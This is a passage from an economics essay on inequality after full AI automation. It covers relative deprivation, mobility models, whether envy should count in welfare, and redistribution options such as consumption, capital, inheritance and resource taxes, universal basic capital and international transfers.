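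Americans surveyed for *Where the streets have no name* were much more likely to compare their income with that of family, friends, coworkers and people their own age than with that of people on their street or in the country as a whole. Connolly (2026) argues in *How Human Nature Can Both Sustain and Combat Economic Inequality* that people react less strongly to the distant rich because human psychology developed in small groups.

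Whom people compare themselves with can change the size of the welfare gap as well as their moods. Suppose an owner spends 10,000 times as much as a non-owner, and a is 0.45 in the formula for relative income.

| Whom people compare themselves with | Welfare gap |
|---|---|
| Everyone uses the same average | 9.2 |
| Owners with owners, non-owners with non-owners | 5.1 |
| Owners with non-owners, non-owners with owners | 13.4 |

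The gap in how deprived owners and non-owners feel is narrowest when neither group compares itself with the other, because owners then compare themselves only with other owners. Astral Codex Ten describes an extreme hypothetical in which rich and poor live on different planets and the average person has never met anyone with a different level of wealth. Or everyone might live in virtual worlds, where a non-owner could choose to be the richest person around.

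The opposite could also happen. Norway put its citizens' tax records online in 2001, which let anyone easily look up a neighbour's income. The economist Ricardo Perez-Truglia found that the difference in happiness between richer and poorer Norwegians then grew by 29 per cent. AI could make other people's lives even more visible. For example, a non-owner's AI doctor might have to tell her about a better treatment that she can't afford.

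Full automation would also remove the colleagues with whom many people now mainly compare themselves. A former nurse might compare herself with friends and relatives instead, some of whom would be owners. A trillionaire she has never met may bother her less than a sister who had the same job but happened to keep $25,000 in shares. Alexander suggests that the most interesting inequality could eventually be between generations, since people alive before the change would have had centuries to invest, while the young would have only a basic income. That would create large wealth gaps within families, where people compare themselves most.

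### Friends who do better

*Mobile but Miserable* (Allmis, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) models people who lose utility for each friend who consumes more than they do. Each person has high or low ability and rich or poor parents. How easily they can earn depends only on their parents when there is no social mobility, and only on their ability when mobility is perfect.

Some mobility makes people better off on the whole, but too much makes them worse off. When mobility is low, the painful comparisons are between equally able people with different parents, and more mobility narrows the gaps between them. Once mobility is high, the painful comparisons are between old friends who grew up in similar families but differ in ability, and more mobility widens those gaps.

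American counties show a similar pattern. Among the least mobile third, mobility and well-being have a correlation of 0.27, compared with −0.08 among the most mobile third. Because the second correlation is very weak and mobile counties may differ from others in many ways, the case for the model depends more on its logic than on these figures.

Allmis and colleagues do not discuss AI, but full automation would probably put a society near the immobile end of their model, because ability would earn little and income would depend mostly on inherited assets. The model implies that more mobility would raise welfare in such a society but also, uncomfortably, that friendships between rich and poor would lower it. If segregation cuts the share of a non-owner's comparisons that are with people from rich families from 25% to 5%, she suffers a fifth as much from comparison, assuming nobody changes their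 spending. Allmis and colleagues want governments to both increase mobility and mix social groups, because mixing raises welfare once mobility is high.

In their model, harm grows faster than the gap, so large gaps do more harm than they do in Yitzhaki's index. If the harm is the square of the gap, multiplying every income by 100 makes the harm 10,000 times as large. But Californian employees minded their rank more than the size of the gap, which suggests that the model is a poor guide to how people would feel about a friend who owned a galaxy.

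### A hierarchy that never changes

Many people tolerate inequality today because they hope to rise. The essay *Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition*, which Alexander discusses on Astral Codex Ten, predicts a future with "social mobility extinct", in which anyone important owes their position to something they or their family did before advanced AI. People without capital could still compete for status among their friends, but they could no longer start a company or otherwise change the wider world.

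The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1973 that poor people in a growing economy may welcome other people's success for a while, but may become angrier if their own turn never comes. He compared them to a driver stuck in a tunnel with two lanes going the same way. When the other lane starts to move, she is pleased at first, because it suggests that hers will move soon. If it never does, she becomes furious and may try to cross into the other lane. Hirschman called the initial pleasure the tunnel effect.

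Claudia Senik found that Russians in the turbulent 1990s were more satisfied when people like them earned more, apparently because they took it as a sign of their own prospects. Stats and Society reports a similar guess about the *Nature* result, that inequality in a stable economy signals opportunity. By contrast, the low-paid University of California employees became less satisfied when they learned that colleagues earned more, even though this could have been good news about future raises.

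Early in the transition to full automation, a neighbour's sudden fortune might give a non-owner hope, since she could buy the same shares. Once ownership had settled, she could learn nothing about her own chances from such a fortune. If hope is the main reason people accept inequality now, resentment could then grow sharply even if non-owners' incomes kept rising.

Alternatively, people might stop wanting what they can't have. By Runciman's definition, a person is deprived only of things she thinks she could feasibly have. In the classic study, of American soldiers in the Second World War, Samuel Stouffer and colleagues found that men in the Military Police, where promotion was rare, were happier with their chances of promotion than men in the Air Corps, where it was common. Airmen saw many of their comrades move up and felt left behind. A fixed hierarchy might also hurt people's self-respect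 less, because nobody could take a non-owner's low rank as proof that she lacked talent or effort.

The soldiers were judging a promotion system they would soon leave, which is very different from accepting a low rank for life. People born after full automation seem most likely to adapt, because they would never have had a career to lose. The first generation would remember the lives they had expected. Even if the ranking stayed fixed, owners could keep getting new goods first. A mother might happily accept never owning a galaxy, but not her child dying of a disease that owners' children survive.

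### Whether envy should count

If non-owners do mind, that still leaves open whether their distress makes the outcome worse. The simplest argument that it does is that unhappiness is bad whatever causes it. An economist who judges people's lives by their own preferences would also need a reason to ignore their preferences about other people's wealth.

Some utilitarians think they have reason to leave envy out of social welfare. John Harsanyi excluded it, along with malice and sadism, because he thought a moral theory based on goodwill towards everyone shouldn't give weight to hostile wishes. Otherwise a bigot's distress at his neighbours' happiness would count against that happiness. Counting envy can also favour destroying wealth that harms nobody, if its destruction would please the poor.

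If non-owners' pain at being outranked doesn't count, owners' pleasure in outranking them shouldn't count either. Much of what very rich people gain from further spending might then be excluded, which would narrow the welfare gap.

Distress at inequality isn't always hostile. The philosopher John Rawls thought envy could be excusable when differences in wealth are so large that they damage people's self-respect. A person may also resent a fortune because she thinks its owner got it unfairly, and her complaint could be correct regardless of her feelings. Patel's objection that it would be hard to justify Larry Page's heirs owning galaxies seems to be of this kind. Zvi Mowshowitz replies that justification isn't important here. He also doubts that every human has a right to a roughly equal share of wealth when far more capable AI minds would have none.

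The weight given to envy can decide whether a gain for owners counts as progress. The economist Amartya Sen proposed measuring social welfare as mean income times one minus the Gini coefficient. Yitzhaki proved that this equals average income minus average deprivation. In the example of ten people, it is 2 − 0.9, or 1.1. If the richest person's income rises from 11 to 21 and nobody else's changes, average income rises to 3, average deprivation to 1.8, and the measure to 1.2. Stark and Budzinski prove that any small gain, however rich the person who receives it, raises this measure. But if each unit of deprivation counted for 1.2 units of income instead of 1, the same change would lower the measure from 0.92 to 0.84.

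A government that cared only about felt deprivation could also reduce it cheaply by hiding the wealth of the rich. Card and colleagues report that about a third of American companies forbid employees to discuss their pay, and their results suggest why employers benefit from this. An owner who kept his fortune secret would cause no envy, but he could still outbid a non-owner for a week at the beach and hire better lawyers than she could.

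## What redistribution could and could not equalise

After full automation, non-owners' purchasing power would depend largely on transfers, and hiding the owners' fortunes would not increase it. In a rich enough economy, a small tax could fund very large transfers, but it would barely change some of the gaps between owners and non-owners.

### What a small share of output would buy

Suppose output per person grows a thousandfold, so that average income rises from $50,000 a year to $50 million, and the government shares 1 per cent of output equally. Everyone then receives $500,000 a year, ten times today's average income. But if everyone spends the same fraction of their budget on natural beaches, someone living only on that payment gets 1 per cent as much beach as the average person. Further growth would raise the payment without changing that percentage.

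The table shows what larger taxes would do if owners were 1 per cent of the population and received all income before tax, everyone spent what they got, and the tax didn't slow the economy.

| Output shared equally | Non-owner's income | Her share of a fixed stock (average = 100%) | Owner's income compared with hers | Welfare gap, log utility | Welfare gap, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $500,000 | 1% | 9,901 times | 9.2 | 0.1 |
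| 10% | $5 million | 10% | 901 times | 6.8 | 0.01 |
| 50% | $25 million | 50% | 101 times | 4.6 | 0.002 |

For comparison, if a non-owner spends $50,000 and an owner spends 100 times as much, the owner is 4.6 units ahead with log utility and 0.99 units ahead if θ is 2. If θ is 2, sharing 1 per cent of output removes nine-tenths of that gap. With log utility, the gap doubles, and the government would have to share half of all output to bring it back to 4.6.

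Zvi Mowshowitz thinks a very small tax would let everyone live in great material comfort, provided that people stay in control and can enforce the tax. Redistribution may be harder earlier, when output has grown less. Paying everyone $50,000 a year would take half of output if output per person had only doubled, but a thousandth of it after thousandfold growth.

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a model where AI replaces some workers and makes others more productive. Keeping the replaced workers' pay at its old level would require a tax on the others, which rises at first as AI improves and can later fall.

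### Taxing what people spend

One proposal is a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally. Suppose the tax doubles every price. An owner with $100 can buy goods worth $50 before tax today. If he invests the money at 30 per cent instead, he has $130 next year, which buys goods worth $65 before tax. He still gains 30 per cent by waiting, so the tax gives him no reason to save less. A 50 per cent tax on his investment income would leave him with $115 and cut that gain to 15 per cent.

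*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) proves that a constant consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-off tax on the wealth people start with. Once wages have disappeared, only the tax on starting wealth remains, and a high enough rate could make everyone's consumption almost equal. If owners were 1 per cent of the population, a tax that took half of all spending and shared the revenue equally among everyone would leave an owner consuming 101 times as much as a non-owner. If the tax took 99 per cent, an owner would consume about twice as much.

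Korinek and Lockwood recommend a consumption tax for the stage when labour's share of income is collapsing but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Taxes on wages would then raise little. Suppose people work 0.5 per cent more when their take-home pay rises by 1 per cent. In their model, a wage tax can then raise at most half of output when capital's share of income is a third, but under 10 per cent of output when that share is 90 per cent. They calculate that a consumption tax of about 37.5 per cent could replace all present American taxes.

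The Harvard economist Matthew Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, doubts that taxing consumption would be a major change, since most rich countries already do it and low rates would be enough in a time of abundance. He worries more about how people would live without jobs. Korinek and Lockwood would pay everyone the same amount, but Weinzierl would rather subsidise work, including currently unpaid work that means a lot to the person doing it. Korinek and Lockwood reply that making payments conditional on work helps only if work has benefits that people overlook when choosing for themselves.

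Consumption can also be hard to tax, because an owner might live on borrowed money or in a mansion he already owns. *Consumption Taxes and the Constitution* (2026) argues that an American consumption tax would probably have to cover both borrowing and the value of living in one's own home, which would raise many of the same constitutional questions as a wealth tax.

### Taxing what people own

Trammell and Patel favour high, progressive taxes on capital, although they expect such taxes to do more economic damage after full automation than they would today. Growth would then come mainly from reinvestment, so a tax that discouraged saving would lower the growth rate.

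Suppose a government can give non-owners 1 per cent of output while the economy grows by 30 per cent a year, or 10 per cent while it grows by 20 per cent. The second policy pays them more for about 29 years. If it started by paying each non-owner $5 million a year, it would be paying nearly $1 billion a year by the time the first policy overtook it. With θ well above 1 and no new goods, a non-owner would hardly notice receiving less after that. If new goods kept extra money valuable, slower growth could leave her much worse off.

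Albrecht objects that capital taxes would hurt workers in the decades before full automation. If savers insist on earning 3 per cent after tax, a 50 per cent tax means investments must earn 6 per cent before tax. People then build fewer machines, and each worker produces less.

A textbook economy shows how large this effect could be. Suppose capital earns a third of income and never wears out, and output is $100,000 per worker. In the long run, the tax reduces output to about $71,000 and the average wage from $67,000 to $47,000. Even if workers received all the revenue, about $12,000 each, they would have only $59,000. A worldwide tax wouldn't prevent this, because savers could still spend their money instead of investing it. The loss would be smaller if savers accepted lower returns. The argument about wages also stops mattering once non-owners live on transfers.

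Taxing inheritances might discourage saving less than other taxes on capital would. Trammell and Patel cite evidence that about half of what people leave to their heirs is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. They suggest taxing large inheritances and topping up small ones, perhaps with a payment to every baby. But Mowshowitz points out that owners might stop dying, which would leave little to inherit.

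Trammell and Patel also consider making rich people spend a minimum fraction of their wealth each year, as American foundations must. If the government confiscated whatever they failed to spend, this would amount to a 100 per cent tax on saving above a limit. Mowshowitz expects the rule to cause enormous waste. It would also reduce the wealth gap by making owners spend money they would otherwise have reinvested. That would widen the gap in spending, and owners might well start bidding for beachfront property.

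### When almost nobody consumes the output

A consumption tax raises little if AI systems, or owners who already have everything they want, reinvest nearly all of the economy's output. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxation at this second stage to harvesting a growing tree, because whatever people take now can't grow further. In their model, an AI owns all the capital, and the government taxes that capital to pay for human consumption. With log utility, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 per cent.

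The best tax rate depends on θ, which measures how quickly marginal utility falls as people get richer. Suppose $100 trillion of capital would grow to $120 trillion in a year without the tax. A 4 per cent tax on that total gives people $4.8 trillion in the first year and lets the capital grow by about 15 per cent. If θ is 2, the best tax is about 11 per cent, which gives them $12.7 trillion and cuts growth to about 7 per cent. Future people will be much richer, so it makes sense to take more now when marginal utility falls quickly.

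The model has only one representative person, so it can't show how to divide the harvest between owners and non-owners. Weinzierl also asks why an AI that people didn't control would let them tax it.

### Spreading ownership

Growiec and colleagues compare these policies in a model where production needs both machines and thinking, and neither can replace the other. People do some of the thinking at first, but production no longer needs them once AI can do all of it. AI software then becomes plentiful because it can run on any available hardware, while machines such as chips and robots remain scarce. The machine owners' share of income therefore rises towards 100 per cent. Software's share falls towards zero, so revenue from a tax on tokens, the units of text that AI models process, would also fall towards zero.

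Their results for full automation, assuming that the government shares any revenue equally, are:

| Policy | Inequality in ownership | Inequality in income |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Falls | Falls |
| Tax on capital | No change | Falls |
| Permits to build chips and robots | No change | Falls |
| Tax on land or energy | No change | Falls somewhat |
| Tax on consumption | No change | Falls somewhat |
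| Tax on tokens | No change | No change |

Universal basic capital gives everyone a stake in the economy's capital. People couldn't sell their stakes or accumulate more of them, since ownership would otherwise become concentrated again. One proposal would make large firms hand part of their shares to a public fund owned equally by everyone. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, governments cap the number of chips and robots and auction permits to build them. Growiec and colleagues think this tax on building would be relatively hard to evade, because companies would pay before building anything.

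A stake in capital also grows automatically with the economy, whereas lawmakers have to decide how fast a basic income rises. If they froze it while the economy grew by 20 per cent a year, its share of output would fall to less than a sixth of the original level within ten years. Growiec and colleagues expect capital owners to lobby for slower increases.

Growiec and colleagues' low rating for the consumption tax seems to conflict with Korinek and Lockwood's advice because the two papers measure different gaps. If everyone saves 95 per cent of their income, Growiec and colleagues' formula implies that a consumption tax that doubles prices reduces the spread of incomes by only about 5 per cent, but the same tax could give non-owners about half of everything that people consume. Growiec and colleagues' model also leaves preferences unspecified, so it can't show which policy would narrow the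 welfare gap most.

### Whether to equalise consumption or ownership

Tom Holden, who thinks only inequality in consumption matters, would tax consumption because taking capital would hurt investment. Trammell and Patel answer that taxes on consumption and capital have much the same effect in the long run, because people eventually spend what they invest. But if owners expected a future government to cut the consumption tax, they could wait and spend their money then.

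Trammell and Patel's main reason for redistributing capital is that it also redistributes power. With a flat consumption tax, capital would still end up in very few hands. In that case they see little reason to keep private ownership, since the state might as well own all the machines, let AI-run firms compete with each other, and share the income. But this would also concentrate power in the hands of whoever ran the state.

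A consumption tax works well for narrowing the spending gap, and so most of the material part of the welfare gap. The case for spreading ownership depends on how much political influence wealth can buy. An owner who buys a newspaper as an investment pays no consumption tax on it, even if they use it to campaign for abolishing the tax. On related grounds, Weinzierl argues for taxing capital even if this slows growth somewhat, because the tax could help people accept the economic system as legitimate.

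In November 2026, Californians rejected a one-time tax of 5 per cent on billionaires' wealth, with 52.9 per cent voting against it, according to Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026). Opponents raised about ten times as much money as supporters. The Google co-founder Sergey Brin alone gave more than $100 million, which shows that even a small part of a fortune can pay for a very large campaign. The money may not have decided the result, since the state's Democratic governor also opposed the tax.

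### Capital that can leave

Owners can also avoid a tax by moving away. The California measure would have applied to anyone who lived in the state on 1 January 2026, ten months before the vote, so billionaires couldn't avoid it by moving after that date. This rule was likely to face a court challenge, according to the California Budget & Policy Center's *Billionaire Tax Explained*.

Capital can move even if its owner stays at home. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its tax. He leaves his existing machines there but makes all new investments in the other country. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, the low-tax country has twice as much of his capital as the high-tax one after around a decade. If it earns 100 per cent, this happens within a year. Full automation would also let him build factories where there are no workers, and perhaps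 eventually in international waters or space.

Governments can respond together, as they sometimes do now. In 2010 the United States pushed Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy by threatening foreign banks with a 30 per cent tax on payments from America. Mowshowitz thinks major powers could enforce a wealth tax on Earth if they wanted to. Trammell and Patel are less confident, because a low-tax country that attracted enough machines could outgrow the rest of the world and become too powerful to threaten.

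Owners can't move land abroad to avoid a tax, and taxing land doesn't reduce its supply. But nobody would want to own land if the tax were higher than the rent, so the tax can't raise more than the small share of income that natural resources earn. Trammell and Patel conclude that a resource tax could not contain inequality. Still, if output per person grew a thousandfold and resources kept their 5 per cent share, taxing all of that income would fund a payment to everyone of 50 times today's average income. Non-owners could then buy plenty of ordinary goods, though the spending gap would remain enormous.

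### Gaps between countries

A national government can redistribute only what it can tax. Suppose one country has 50 times as much capital and income per person as another. Even if each country divided its income equally among its own residents, people in the richer country would have 50 times as much to spend. With log utility, this is a welfare gap of 3.9 units, compared with 4.6 units between an owner and a non-owner who spends a hundredth as much.

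Statistics for a single country can hide this. Growiec and colleagues point out that inequality inside a country falls if foreigners own more of its machines, because fewer of its people receive income from them. The country is also poorer, since that income goes abroad. Natural resources would help some poor countries, but foreigners often own those too, and they own about half of South Africa's.

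A worldwide payment would reach many more people. World output per person is now roughly $14,000 a year. If it grew a thousandfold, sharing 1 per cent of world output equally would give everyone about $140,000 a year. Trammell and Patel think transfers between countries would become more valuable, but consider them even more utopian than a global capital tax. Non-owners in poor countries can't vote in the countries where most owners live.

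Existing aid gives some idea of what rich countries might give voluntarily. In 2024 the main donor governments gave about a third of 1 per cent of their national income, or roughly $30 for each person in the developing world. Several have since cut their aid. If they gave the same fraction after thousandfold growth, all of it directly to people, each person would receive about $30,000 a year. A non-owner in a rich country that shared a tenth of its output would receive about $5 million a year.
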